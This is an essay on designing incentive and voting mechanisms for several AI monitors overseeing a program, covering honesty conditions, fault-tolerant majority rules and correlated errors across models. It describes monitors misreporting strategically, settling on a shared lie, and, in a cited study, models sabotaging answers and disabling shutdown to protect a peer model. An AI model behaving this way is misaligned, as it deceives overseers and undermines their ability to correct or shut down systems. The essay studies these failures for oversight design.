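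Testing costs ½x². The company wants to maximise the monitors' combined benefit minus this cost, so the best amount of testing is 1 + γ(I − 1) times the sum of all the risks. The company doesn't know the risks, so it has to use the monitors' reports instead. Monitor i reports rᵢ, and the other monitors' reports add up to R.

If the company simply acted on the reports, every monitor would exaggerate, since it would enjoy the testing without paying for it. Bergemann and Morris therefore charge monitor i an amount that grows with its report. With the charge included, its payoff is 1 + γ(I − 1) times

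(θᵢ + γT)(rᵢ + R) − γrᵢR − ½rᵢ².

The first term is its benefit from the testing, and the other two are the charge. Raising rᵢ slightly changes this expression at the rate θᵢ + γT − γR − rᵢ, which is zero when

rᵢ = θᵢ + γ(T − R).

The monitor's best report is therefore its true finding plus γ times the total by which the others understate theirs. If the others are honest, T equals R and the best report is the truth, whatever the others found and however large γ is. Honesty is thus always ex-post optimal here, but it is a dominant strategy only when γ is 0.

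From the reports, the company infers that testing is worth rᵢ + γR to monitor i, but its true value to monitor i is θᵢ + γT. Monitor i does best by making the two equal, which is what the formula describes. If γ is 0.2 and one colleague overstates by 0.3, the company overestimates testing's value to monitor i by 0.06, so monitor i lowers its own report by 0.06. This corrects the company's estimate of testing's value to monitor i, but it removes only a fifth of the colleague's overstatement from the total.

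### When suspicion dies out

Suppose each monitor is unsure what the others will report but knows that they respond rationally to their rewards, that they know this about one another, and so on. Which false reports could a monitor still have a reason to make?

At the outset, a monitor might expect anything. Each of its I − 1 colleagues could be off by as much as 1, so the largest correction it could justify is γ(I − 1). But its colleagues are in the same position, so it can conclude that none of them will be off by more than γ(I − 1) either. The largest correction it can justify is then γ(I − 1) times γ(I − 1). After k rounds of this reasoning, no monitor misreports by more than

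(γ(I − 1))ᵏ.

If γ(I − 1) is below 1, the limit shrinks towards zero and honesty is the only report left. The condition is therefore

γ < 1/(I − 1).

If γ(I − 1) is 1 or more, the reasoning excludes nothing. With five monitors, γ has to be below 0.25, and the formula gives these limits:

| γ | Largest misreport after 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | Rounds needed to get below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
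| 0.10 | 0.064 | 0.0001 | 6 |
| 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.11 | 21 |
| 0.24 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 113 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | Never gets there |

Adding monitors is a common remedy for mistakes, but it makes this condition harder to meet, because the combined weight a monitor puts on all its colleagues' findings has to stay below 1. Two monitors meet it with any γ below 1, while 101 monitors need a γ below 0.01.

Bergemann and Morris call the general version of the condition the *contraction property*. It requires that, in any collection of misreports the agents might be making, at least one agent has a misreport large enough that its effect on the company's estimate of that agent's valuation outweighs any effect the others' misreports could have. That agent would gain by reporting closer to the truth, so the others can stop expecting that misreport, and the argument repeats with the smaller collection.

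Agents may also put different weights on different colleagues. If the sizes of these weights are entered in a square matrix with zeros on the diagonal, the property holds exactly when the matrix's largest eigenvalue is below 1. For example, if monitor 1 puts a weight of 2 on monitor 2's finding and monitor 2 puts a weight of 0.3 on monitor 1's, the largest eigenvalue is the square root of 2 × 0.3, about 0.77. The property therefore holds even though monitor 1 cares more about its colleague's part than its own. It can fail only when the weights form a loop, as they do when two monitors each put weight on the other's finding. If the monitors are arranged in a line and each puts weight only on the findings of those before it, the largest eigenvalue is zero however large the weights are. This arrangement prevents endless rounds of correction, but a lie at the front of the line can still distort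 every report after it.

### Why a cleverer mechanism does not help

Bergemann and Morris prove that when the contraction property fails, better questions or different payments cannot restore honesty in a mechanism that has to produce the right decision whatever the agents believe about one another.

An example with five monitors and a γ of 0.5 shows why. Suppose monitor 1 has found a risk of 0.9 and is certain that each colleague found 0.3. Each unit of testing is worth 0.9 + 0.5 × (4 × 0.3) = 1.5 to it. If it has instead found a risk of 0.1 and is certain that each colleague found 0.7, each unit is worth 0.1 + 0.5 × (4 × 0.7) = 1.5, so it ranks every combination of testing and payment the same way in both cases. If it also expects the same messages from its colleagues in both cases, any message that is best for it in the first is also best in the second, whatever the company asks and however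 it pays for the answers.

The company could separate the two cases only if monitor 1 had to expect different messages from its colleagues in each. That would require some message to be reasonable for a colleague with one finding and unreasonable for a colleague with another. But the company could separate a colleague's findings only if that colleague also had to expect different messages from the others, so the process of eliminating unreasonable messages cannot start.

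Bergemann and Morris can construct such beliefs for every finding from 0 to 1 only when γ(I − 1) is at least 1. At a γ of 0.2, for example, a monitor that found no risk would have to believe that its colleagues each found 1.125, which is above the maximum of 1.

The theorem also covers mechanisms in which agents report more than their findings, such as their beliefs about their colleagues. Economists had used elaborate mechanisms of this kind to get rid of bad equilibria. These mechanisms relied on what the designer knew about the agents' beliefs, and they lose their advantage when the designer doesn't know those beliefs.

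This is a demanding standard, and the beliefs in the example are odd. A monitor that found 0.9 thinks that all its colleagues found 0.3, but a monitor that found 0.3 would think its colleagues had found 0.6, and these beliefs cannot both be right. Economists often assume a *common prior*, meaning that all the agents' beliefs come from one shared view of how findings are distributed. Bergemann and Morris, citing their 2008 work, report that with a common prior, every equilibrium of the testing example gives the right decision for any γ between 0 and 1.

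How reassuring this is depends on the monitors. Copies of one model probably have closer priors than models from different developers do. But copies are also more likely to miss the same flaws, so a designer who varies the monitors to catch more mistakes may give up the shared beliefs that keep their reports honest. The common-prior result, like other equilibrium results, also does not cover a deviant agent.

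### When every agent wants the right decision

In the testing example, the contraction property fails for any number of monitors if they all want exactly what the company wants. Testing is then worth the same to every monitor, so γ is 1. The property requires γ to be strictly below 1/(I − 1), which is never more than 1. Honesty is still ex-post optimal in this case, as it was under outcome pay.

This happens because the shared goal makes each monitor more willing to misreport, and one with a γ of 1 adjusts its report to cancel the whole of any error it expects. Suppose four such monitors each correctly expect the fifth to overstate by 0.3, and each lowers its own report by 0.3. The total goes from 0.3 too high to 0.9 too low. Any set of corrections adding up to 0.3 would have removed the error exactly, but the monitors report simultaneously and their rewards don't determine which of them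 should make the correction.

Outcome pay has this weakness even when nobody starts with a lie. If only part 3 is flawed in the three-monitor example, the company should release the program and patch it. Monitor 3 honestly reports the flaw. Monitor 1 wrongly suspects monitor 3 of hiding flaws, so it compensates by falsely reporting its own sound part as flawed. The company counts two "flawed" verdicts and holds the program back. All three monitors lose their point, even though they all wanted the right decision.

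γ can be high even when monitors' interests differ. Bergemann and Morris show how γ can arise from the quality of the agents' information. In their model, each of two agents wants to know the sum of a quantity that matters to both and one that matters only to itself, and observes that sum with some error. If the quantities and errors all have the same variance, γ is 0.2. If one agent's error has four times that variance, its γ rises to 0.8, because it has to rely more on what the other agent observed. If only the shared quantity is left, γ is 1 for two equally accurate agents.

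For oversight this is an unfortunate pattern, because γ is high under the same conditions that lead companies to use several monitors.

### The same limit in auctions

Chung and Ely found the same limit earlier in a study of auctions. Each of *n* bidders has a test result, and the item is worth *a* times a bidder's own result plus the sum of the others' results to that bidder. In the generalised second-price auction, honesty is an ex-post equilibrium whenever *a* is at least 1. Chung and Ely ask whether bidders would also arrive at honesty by discarding unprofitable reports step by step.

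With three bidders and a equal to 4, the item is worth 2.4 to a bidder whose result is 0.6, even if the others' results are both zero. If the highest rival report is r, the price is at most 6r. Winning is therefore profitable whenever r is below 0.4, and reporting less than 0.4 can only make the bidder miss profitable wins. All the bidders can reason this way, so none will report less than two thirds of its result. A rival report of r then comes from a result of at most 1.5r, and the bidder can work out that winning would lose it money whenever r is above 0.8. So it shouldn't report more than 0.8. Further rounds of this reasoning raise the lower limit on its report to 0.53 and then 0.58, and the two limits converge on 0.6.

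With three or more bidders, Chung and Ely prove that the limits meet only if a is greater than n − 1, which means a bidder's own result must have more weight than all the others' results combined. Dividing by a gives Bergemann and Morris's condition, with γ equal to 1/a. With two bidders, the usual single-crossing condition is enough.

In the auction described earlier, where the item was worth s₁ + ½s₂ to bidder 1, a is 2. With two bidders, a is greater than n − 1, so step-by-step reasoning leads to honesty. If a third bidder joins on the same terms, a only equals n − 1, and the reasoning no longer leads there. Honesty is still an ex-post equilibrium, so a designer who checked only for that would miss the change.

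Chung and Ely left open whether an auction that let bidders send richer messages might do better. They had some reason to think so, since richer messages do help in an example they give outside auctions. Bergemann and Morris's theorem, which uses a slightly different rule for discarding reports, implies that no such auction can work for every belief.

### One deviant among five

Both results assume that every agent discards reports that cannot serve its interests, but a deviant agent may keep making them. The figures below are new calculations that apply Bergemann and Morris's best-response formula to an invented case with five monitors. One monitor overstates its finding by 0.3 whatever the others do. The other four respond to their rewards, and their findings are far enough from 0 and 1 to leave room for corrections.

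Suppose first that γ is 0.2 and all four know about the lie. Each would lower its report by 0.06 if it were the only one to respond, but it knows that the other three will respond too. If each understates by e, the errors of an honest monitor's colleagues add up to 0.3 − 3e, so

e = 0.2 × (0.3 − 3e),

which gives an e of 0.0375. The four corrections remove 0.15 from the total and leave an error of 0.15. The welfare loss from choosing the wrong amount of testing grows with the square of the error, so halving the error removes three quarters of the loss. In this case the honest monitors' false reports do some good.

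If γ is 0.5, the same calculation gives a correction of 0.06 each and a remaining error of only 0.06. But the monitors have to arrive at those corrections. Suppose they start by reporting honestly, and in each round all four respond fully to what the others reported in the round before.

| Round | Error in each honest monitor's report | Error in the sum of all five reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.3 |
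| 1 | −0.15 | −0.3 |
| 2 | +0.075 | +0.6 |
| 3 | −0.2625 | −0.75 |
| 4 | +0.24375 | +1.275 |

Each round overshoots by 50% more than the last, until the reports reach the ends of the scale. By round 4, the four honest monitors have made the error more than four times as large as the original lie.

Whether the errors settle depends partly on how fast the monitors adjust. If each monitor moves only halfway towards its best response in every round, the errors run −0.075, −0.056 and −0.061, and settle at −0.06. With full adjustment, they also settle if γ is below 1/3. This limit is higher than the 1/4 needed for five monitors because the deviant's report is fixed and only four monitors are reacting to one another.

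Now suppose there is no deviant, but each of the five agents suspects one colleague of overstating by 0.3 and believes the rest are honest. With γ back at 0.2, each understates by 0.06, so an audit would find that all five reports are false. The total is then 0.3 too low, an error as large as the one each agent suspected. If each also expects the other three to make corrections, it understates by 0.0375 and the total is about 0.19 too low.

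Monitors may know that one of them is unreliable but not which one, or in which direction it errs. Let m be the largest misreport that an honest monitor could then justify. In the worst case, it expects an error of 0.3 from the deviant and m from each of the other three honest monitors, all in the same direction, so m = 0.2 × (0.3 + 3m), which gives m = 0.15. If all four honest monitors guess wrongly and misreport in the deviant's direction, the total is off by 0.9, three times the deviant's error. A single deviant can therefore lead the others to misreport even when the contraction property holds. The property limits how large those misreports can be, whereas at a γ of 1/3 or more they are limited only by the end of the scale.

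Correction helps when the monitors know about the deviation and tends to do harm when they are guessing, but they don't need to be certain for it to help. Suppose the four honest monitors all suspect the same colleague and think it overstates by 0.3 with probability q, while the true probability is p. At a γ of 0.2, each understates by 0.0375q, which reduces the average squared error as long as q is less than 4p. Monitors who suspect the right agent can overestimate this probability considerably and still reduce the error, because at this γ they correct only half of the error they expect. The damage in the previous examples came from suspecting honest colleagues or getting the direction of the deviation wrong.

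If the company repairs the deviant monitor without telling the others, they will keep correcting for it by understating by 0.0375 each. The total will then be 0.15 too low, even though no monitor still has a reason to misreport.

### Whether language models reason this way

One objection is that these agents are much more calculating than language models. To make a corrective misreport deliberately, a model must be willing to report something false, predict what the others will report, and work out a suitable response. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that current AI agents may lack sophisticated beliefs about one another's beliefs, and write that "we simply don't know". They expect that future systems might be better than people at strategic reasoning.

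There is good evidence that models will misreport when rewards favour it. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which each model restated its confidence under various payoff rules while its answer and evidence stayed fixed. When the rule simply selected the most confident agents, stated confidence was 0.218 higher than under a neutral request. Adding a Brier score cut the difference to 0.070, but about half of the eligible agents still exaggerated enough to pass the cutoff for selection. However, these models exaggerated for their own benefit, not to offset another agent's lie.

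Agents can find it hard to misreport to their own advantage. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) compares procedures that match agents to partners according to the preferences they report. Under the Boston mechanism, which is known to be easy to manipulate, agents that lied about their preferences often got a better partner. Under a more complex procedure called EADA, lying often left them worse off. The study did not establish whether these agents misunderstood the rules or reasoned too elaborately about them. If an honest agent misreports to correct for another's false report and does it badly, a company that relies on the reports may be worse off than if the agent had made no correction.

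Other experiments found less strategic behaviour. In the advice game of *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), an adviser knows a number and wants the listener to act as if it were somewhat higher. The difference is the adviser's bias. In the theoretical equilibrium, the adviser reveals only a rough range. Without further guidance, eight models announced the number plus their bias, which a listener who knew the pattern could subtract. Reasoning models could compute the equilibrium ranges once the prompt stated how many there were, and the strongest did so in 84% to 99% of its messages. But using the ranges would have hurt the adviser in 29 of 32 settings, so the experiment does not show what models would do if vagueness benefited the adviser. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) found that prompting agents to be strategic barely changed how they communicated, but its design could not show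 whether they were unable or unwilling to do so.

The closest evidence on known and guessed deviations comes from *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026). Zhang and Sarkar had four models play games against opponents that reasoned to a set depth. A level-0 opponent doesn't reason about others, a level-1 opponent responds to level 0, and so on. When the prompt described the opponent's level, three of the models chose exactly the right response in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the game, in tests that required up to ten steps of reasoning. The fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did so in 41% to 54% of trials, usually missing because it stopped one step short.

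When the models had to infer an opponent's level from 30 past moves instead, accuracy depended heavily on the game. Even with fairly consistent opponents, it was 80% to 91% in one game, 55% to 66% in another, 10% to 18% in a third and under 3% in the last. The models also did badly against level-0 opponents, because they identified the opponent's fixed move correctly but then reasoned several steps too far when choosing a response. A monitor that reports "sound" whatever it finds is a level-0 opponent, so this error would be a concern in a group with a simple deviant.

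These results also matter for the contraction property, which depends on agents completing the elimination. With five monitors and a γ of 0.2, ten rounds of reasoning still allow misreports of up to 0.11. Models that start by assuming everyone is honest need no rounds, because honesty is already their best response. The depth of their reasoning matters only once they suspect someone of misreporting.

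Interdependence seems to make models less predictable in general. In *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had groups of 50 GPT-5 agents decide whether to join a project that was worth more to each member as more agents joined. Without any history, the number that joined differed from the theoretical equilibrium by an average of 6.7 agents when the benefit per participant was 0.25, and by 14.0 when it was 0.75. At the higher benefit, six rounds of history reduced the error from 11.1 to 5.2 when the cost of joining rose steadily, but only from 18.7 to 13.9 in one sequence where the cost changed irregularly. Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents were mostly extrapolating trends, not reasoning about one another. The evidence is not clear-cut, because history still helped somewhat in the irregular sequence.

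In Teo (2026), *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, models from the older Qwen 2.5 family did not appear to revise their beliefs about others. People usually contribute less to a shared pot as a game goes on and they see others holding back. The models' contributions stayed flat or rose, even when the prompt announced the last round. Models like these would be unlikely to start a spiral of corrections, but they would not make helpful corrections either.

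Training might produce corrective misreports without any such reasoning. In the testing example, a monitor's payoff rises as its report approaches θᵢ + γ(T − R). If one monitor consistently overstates throughout training, the others will on average get higher payoffs when they understate, so reinforcement learning will favour understating. Small training steps resemble the gradual adjustment above, so the reports might well settle down instead of spiralling. The trained monitors would then understate habitually, and could continue to do so in groups that have no deviant to correct for.

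## Mechanisms that tolerate a set number of faulty agents

The honest monitors in the last example did the most damage when they guessed wrong about a colleague. Under some rules they don't have to guess, because honesty is best whichever colleague is faulty and whatever it does. Making honesty a dominant strategy would guarantee this, but that is rarely possible when overseers share a question. Eliaz requires only that honesty be best as long as no more than k agents are faulty.

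### Planning for k faults

In Eliaz's model, a planner wants an outcome that depends on the agents' preferences. The agents know one another's preferences, but the planner does not. The planner and the non-faulty agents know that at most k agents are faulty, but not which ones, how many there are, or what the faulty agents will do.

Eliaz pictures the agents in separate rooms, each in front of a computer. The planner emails them the rules and suggests an action to each. Up to k agents may have missed or misunderstood the email. Following the suggestion should still be best for any agent that understood it.

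Let sᵢ be the planner's suggestion to agent i. Let M be any group of at most k other agents, who take some actions xₘ, while the remaining agents follow their suggestions, sᵣ. The rule g turns everyone's actions into an outcome. The suggestions form a *k-fault-tolerant equilibrium* if, for agent i,

g(sᵢ, sᵣ, xₘ) is at least as good as g(xᵢ, sᵣ, xₘ),

and this holds for every agent i, every alternative action xᵢ, every group M and everything that group might do.

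When k is 0, the group M is empty and the definition describes a Nash equilibrium. When k is n − 1, M can contain all the other agents, so following the suggestion is a dominant strategy. Values of k in between give guarantees of intermediate strength.

Even in a second-price auction, where honesty is a dominant strategy, a single faulty bidder can bid above everyone's true valuation and win an item that should have gone to someone else. Eliaz therefore requires a mechanism's k-fault-tolerant equilibria to produce exactly the outcomes the planner's decision rule allows. The outcome must also remain one the rule allows after any k agents depart from such an equilibrium.

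### Why one fault takes five monitors

Suppose the company now gives the whole program to every monitor, and they all find the same serious flaw. The company should hold the program back. It decides whether to do so by majority vote. Monitor 3 is faulty and says "sound". Monitor 2 is not faulty, but it prefers to have the program released.

Suppose three monitors vote on a flawed program that monitor 2 wants released. If monitor 1 votes "flawed" and monitor 3 votes "sound", monitor 2 can get the program released by voting "sound". Honesty is therefore not a 1-fault-tolerant equilibrium. *Direct Implementation with Minimally Honest Individuals* (Ortner, 2015) gives an example of this kind and notes that similar ones exist for four agents. With four monitors, monitor 2 can force a tie, which is enough if the company releases the program after a tie. If the company holds the program back instead,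 the same problem arises when the program is sound and a monitor wants to block it.

With five monitors, monitors 2 and 3 together have two votes against the other monitors' three. Monitor 2 cannot change the decision, so it has nothing to gain by lying.

In general, k faulty agents and one self-interested agent must together make up less than half the group. That requires k + 1 < n/2, or

k < n/2 − 1,

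which is the bound in Eliaz's main theorem. One fault takes five agents, two take seven and three take nine. Eliaz borrowed the idea of fault tolerance from computer science, where a non-faulty processor does what its programmer told it to do. If the company could count on that kind of obedience, k + 1 honest votes would outweigh k faulty ones, and three monitors would be enough for one fault. The other two are the price of not trusting the motives of the monitors that work properly.

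### When all five tell the same lie

Besides honesty, the five-monitor vote has another 1-fault-tolerant equilibrium, in which all five monitors say "sound" about the flawed program. Even if one monitor is faulty and says "flawed", and a second joins it, "sound" still wins by three votes to two. No monitor can change the decision by switching its own vote, so even one that wants the program held back has no reason to stop lying.

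Three monitors that all want the right decision avoid this problem. If one says "flawed" by accident, either of the others can complete a majority for "flawed" by telling the truth. Adding two monitors makes both an honest majority and a lying majority safer from a fault.

The company needs a rule that lets two dissenters overturn a lying majority but not a truthful one. Eliaz's solution is to consider what the dissenters stand to gain. To see how it works, suppose monitors 1 and 2 want the right decision, while monitors 3, 4 and 5 want the program released whatever its condition. The company knows this, but it does not know whether the program is flawed. Each monitor announces a verdict, a decision and a whole number. Applied to this case, with k equal to 1, Eliaz's rules are:

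- If at least four monitors announce the same verdict and the decision that fits it, the company follows them.
- If exactly three do, the company follows them unless the other two agree on an alternative that neither would prefer if the three were telling the truth.
- In all other cases, the monitor with the highest number chooses the decision.

Suppose monitor 1 is faulty and says "sound, release it", while everyone else truthfully says "flawed, hold it back". Monitor 3 would like to say the same as monitor 1. But monitor 3 always prefers release, so the company would ignore both reports and hold the program back.

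Suppose everyone falsely says "sound, release it" except monitor 1, which is faulty and says "flawed, hold it back". If monitor 2 also says "flawed, hold it back", the company accepts their dissent, because neither monitor would want to hold the program back if it were sound, as the majority says. Monitor 2 therefore gains by telling the truth, so the shared lie is no longer a 1-fault-tolerant equilibrium.

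The contest over the highest number is meant to make wider disagreements unstable. Any monitor that dislikes the result can name a higher number, so such a disagreement is stable only if nearly every monitor already has the outcome it likes best. Ortner notes that economists have criticised these "integer games" as implausible.

Eliaz proves that the construction works when there are at least three agents, k is within the bound, and the planner's decision rule has two properties.

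One condition is *k-monotonicity*. Suppose the rule allows outcome c under the agents' old preferences but not under their new ones. There must then be an alternative b and a group of at least k + 1 agents who all liked c at least as much as b under the old preferences, and at least one of them must prefer b under the new ones. In the example, monitors 1 and 2 both prefer holding the program back (c) when it is flawed and releasing it (b) when it is sound, so the rule is 1-monotonic. If only monitor 1 cared about the flaw, the company could not tell that monitor's honest dissent from a fault. If no monitor's preferences depended on the flaw, none would have a reason to reveal it. When the rule allows only one outcome for each set of preferences, every mechanism of this kind requires k-monotonicity.

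The other property is *no veto power*. If all agents but one rank an outcome at the top, the rule must allow that outcome. A company whose monitors included four that always ranked release at the top would therefore have to accept the release of flawed programs, which it presumably would not do.

Monitor 2 breaks the shared lie only if it thinks another monitor may be faulty. If all five are confident that nobody is, the lie is still an ordinary Nash equilibrium, and the theorem doesn't rule it out. Eliaz admits this, but argues that agents are unlikely to settle on such an equilibrium because each would have to know exactly what the others predict about the faulty agents, which is very hard. This defence looks weaker for AI overseers, since copies of one model may find it easy to predict one another's predictions.

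### A slight preference for honesty

The company could keep the plain majority vote if its monitors had even a slight dislike of lying. Ortner assumes that agents prefer the truth whenever a lie would gain them nothing. If all five monitors say "sound" about a flawed program, no single monitor can change the decision, so each would rather be honest.

In a harder case, three monitors that want release falsely say "sound" and the other two truthfully say "flawed". Each of the three has a decisive vote, so each keeps lying. But if one of the two honest monitors were faulty and also said "sound", release would have one more vote than it needs. Any of the three could then tell the truth without losing the release, and would prefer to. The three-to-two split is therefore not a 1-fault-tolerant equilibrium. Ortner proves that with five or more agents of this kind, the only 1-fault-tolerant equilibrium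 is honesty.

This result doesn't require k-monotonicity, so it holds even if all five monitors want the program released. A designer should be wary of this, because the three-to-two split is still a Nash equilibrium, and one that all five would prefer to honesty. Ortner shows that when every agent prefers the wrong outcome, no mechanism can remove all such equilibria, even if the agents dislike lying. So the result depends heavily on the agents taking possible faults into account.

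Ortner also has an argument that doesn't depend on this, in which the monitors vote repeatedly. When a monitor reconsiders its vote, it usually picks the vote that would have been best in the previous round, but occasionally makes a mistake. With five monitors, it takes at least two mistakes to leave the honest equilibrium and at most one to return to it, so if mistakes are rare, the group is honest most of the time in the long run.

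### Awarding a prize

For some problems, Eliaz gives simpler mechanisms that need no integer game. One awards a single prize, such as an apartment, to whichever agent values it most. Eliaz assumes that each agent would most like to win the prize itself, would next prefer that it go to the agent who values it most, and would rather nobody won it than see it go to anyone else.

In an example with five agents, A to E, at most one is faulty, and A values the prize most. Each agent names a winner and lists a group of agents.

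- If at least four agents name the same winner, that agent gets the prize.
- If exactly three do, that agent still gets it, unless the other two both name someone outside their pair. Then that person gets it.
- Otherwise the planner keeps the prize, with one exception. An agent can claim it by naming itself and listing its supporters, including itself, if they number at least two and form the largest such group.

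Suppose the honest agents all name A, and C is faulty. B cannot win the prize even with C's help, because two dissenters cannot award it to either of themselves. They could give it to D or E, but B would rather A had it, so B does best by naming A.

If everyone names D instead, a fault can let the others change the outcome. For example, if C names A by mistake, B names A too because it prefers A to D, and together they overturn the majority. The exception in the last rule destabilizes cases in which the agents disagree so widely that nobody wins. If a faulty agent names E, for example, E may be able to claim the prize by naming itself and listing itself and the faulty agent.

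In both of Eliaz's constructions, dissenters can overturn a majority only in a way that would not benefit them if the majority were right. To apply this to oversight, a designer has to know what would benefit each monitor, which developers often don't know. But Eliaz shows that the results also hold when the faulty agents' preferences are unknown, provided all the non-faulty agents have the same preferences. Four monitors that want the right decision and one with an unknown goal would meet this condition.

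### When monitors know different things

So far, we have assumed that every monitor knows whether the program is flawed. In the original example, none of the three monitors knew, because each had read a different part. Doghmi and Ziad (2007), in *Fault Tolerant Bayesian Implementation in Exchange Economies*, extend Eliaz's approach to private information. They study economies in which agents trade goods and each agent may know only part of the state of the world. An agent's strategy must now maximize its expected payoff given what it knows, whatever the faulty agents do. The bound on k is the same, but they use a version of k-monotonicity based on expected payoffs.

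Their proof also requires that no agent have exclusive information. If any group of at least k + 1 agents loses a member, the remaining members must together still know the full state. The planner can then compare what each agent says with what the others know, and doesn't need a separate incentive for agents to reveal their information.

This condition is strict because it implies that any k agents must together know everything. When k is 1, each agent has to know everything on its own, so there is no private information and the extension adds nothing to Eliaz's case. When k is 2, the company needs seven monitors, and any two of them must together have read the whole program, so at most one of the seven can have skipped any given part. Doghmi and Ziad leave open what happens when agents have exclusive information, as monitors do when a company divides a long program among them.

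A company can nominally meet the condition by giving every monitor the whole program. Five monitors then do five times as much reading as three that each take a third, and they still may not all know the same things afterwards. If only one monitor notices a subtle flaw, the other four outvote it, just as they would outvote a faulty monitor. A majority vote that tolerates faulty monitors therefore also discards rare discoveries, which are a large part of why a company wants extra monitors.

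### Choosing k

Eliaz compares the planner to an engineer who tells customers how many failures a network can survive, so they can decide whether to adopt it. For AI systems, it is much less clear how the designer would arrive at that number.

If more than k agents are faulty, the guarantee no longer applies. Suppose the company plans for one faulty monitor out of five, but monitors 1 and 2 both falsely call a flawed program sound. According to the other three, these two have nothing to gain from its release, so the company accepts their dissent and releases the program.

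But setting k high as a precaution can also make the mechanism fail. Eliaz points out that a mechanism designed for k faults may not work for k − 1. With seven monitors and a k of 2, it takes three dissenters to overturn a shared lie. If the monitors believe that at most one of them is faulty, none of them can expect two others to dissent too, so the lie is stable again. Eliaz leaves to future research the search for a mechanism that works for every number of faults up to k.

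The number of faulty agents may also change over time. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that fault-tolerance theory in computer science usually assumes a fixed and known number. In a deployed system, a malicious prompt can spread from one agent to another, or an attacker can compromise a component that many agents use. The survey's objections that language models behave randomly and that their faults may develop gradually are less serious, because Eliaz's definition can cope with both. It allows a faulty agent to do anything, and a good model that makes a random error counts as faulty for that decision.

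Eliaz suggests that faulty agents might also be agents still learning the rules. The mechanism then guarantees the right outcome in every round as long as the number of learners stays within the bound. A group of models that a company trains together would exceed the bound at first, since all of them would be learning at once.

### Faults that copies share

Any bound on k, the number of faulty monitors, is easier to believe if faults are independent. Suppose each of five monitors is faulty in 1% of cases. With independent faults, two or more are faulty at once in about 0.1% of cases. If the five are copies of one model and share all their faults, all five are faulty at once in 1% of cases. Eliaz's theorem is still true for the copies, but k is either 0 or 5, and no mechanism can tolerate faults in all five monitors.

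Real models fall somewhere in between. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven model families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of the 1,000 items, Kohli took the most common answer from 100 people as correct. Under Eliaz's bound, nine agents could tolerate three faults, but all nine models were wrong on 51 items. Fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

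Kohli also estimates how many independent votes the panel is worth. If the average correlation between two judges' errors is φ, a panel of m judges is worth

m / (1 + (m − 1)φ)

votes. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, that comes to 2.18. However many similar judges one added, the total could not exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for its best member and roughly 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. Many of the items were ones that people disagree about, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. But Kohli found a similar value, 2.0, on a different task in which the models chose the better of two answers.

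Using models from different developers is the obvious remedy, but it may not help much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate of joint acceptance is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is what independent errors would produce, and the second is the effect of correlation. If two monitors each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 1% of false claims.

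Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on five datasets. They asked the models directly and also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read verdicts from the models' internal activations. With one type of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 for two models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. For the two monitors above, those correlations would give joint acceptance rates of 4.2% and 3.3%. The measured rates were 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another type of probe, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family, at 8.9% against 8.4%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a company would do better to choose monitors for their accuracy than for their developer.

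A company can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. For example, it can ask two models whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether 61 is larger. If both models say yes to both questions, they share an error. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that such checks revealed between 30% and 78% of the models' shared errors. In the remaining cases, both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which the check cannot distinguish from both models being right. A company can therefore use the check to find that its chosen k is too low, but not to confirm that k is high enough.

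*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes choosing a panel by the measured correlations between its members' errors as well as by the number of faults it could survive. It cites an older finding by Knight and Leveson that software versions written by separate teams can fail together. Measured correlations give a more realistic estimate of ordinary mistakes than assuming independence does. But they come from past tasks, and they only estimate risk; they don't guarantee protection against everything a faulty agent might do.

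Past correlations may also understate the problem on the questions that matter most. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that training on human approval leaves behind the errors that human reviewers are least likely to catch. They expect shared weights, data and training methods to make AI systems' errors more correlated than those of human researchers. They don't measure this, but their argument concerns work that people can't easily check, where a company would have the most trouble measuring correlations.

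Models can also share a motive. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all eight models tested, including ones from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, misbehaved to protect another model from being shut down. Nobody had told them to protect it. They deliberately put errors in their answers, disabled shutdown processes or pretended to comply, at rates of up to 99%. If a company asks five such models whether to shut down a sixth, any number of the five could be faulty, even if each comes from a different developer.

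## Protocols that agents run among themselves

In every mechanism so far, the company collects the reports and applies the rules. Sometimes the participants have no one they all trust to do that job. If the company has another model collect the monitors' verdicts, that model may be deviant too. If the agents belong to several companies, each company may distrust the others' software. The agents then have to reach a decision by sending one another messages, which lets a deviant agent report "sound" to one agent and "flawed" to another.

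Computer scientists have traditionally studied such protocols by dividing agents into good ones, which follow instructions, and bad ones, which do anything to wreck the result. Economists assume that every agent pursues its own interest. *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) combined the two approaches to study protocols that face both self-interested agents and bad ones.

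### Resilience and immunity

A set of strategies is *k-resilient* if no coalition of up to k agents can gain by departing from it together. A Nash equilibrium is 1-resilient, but it may not be 2-resilient. In one of Halpern's examples, each player chooses 0 or 1. If everyone chooses 0, everyone gets a payoff of 1. If exactly two players choose 1, those two get 2 each and the others get nothing. Otherwise nobody gets anything. When everyone is choosing 0, no player gains by switching alone, but any pair gains by switching together.

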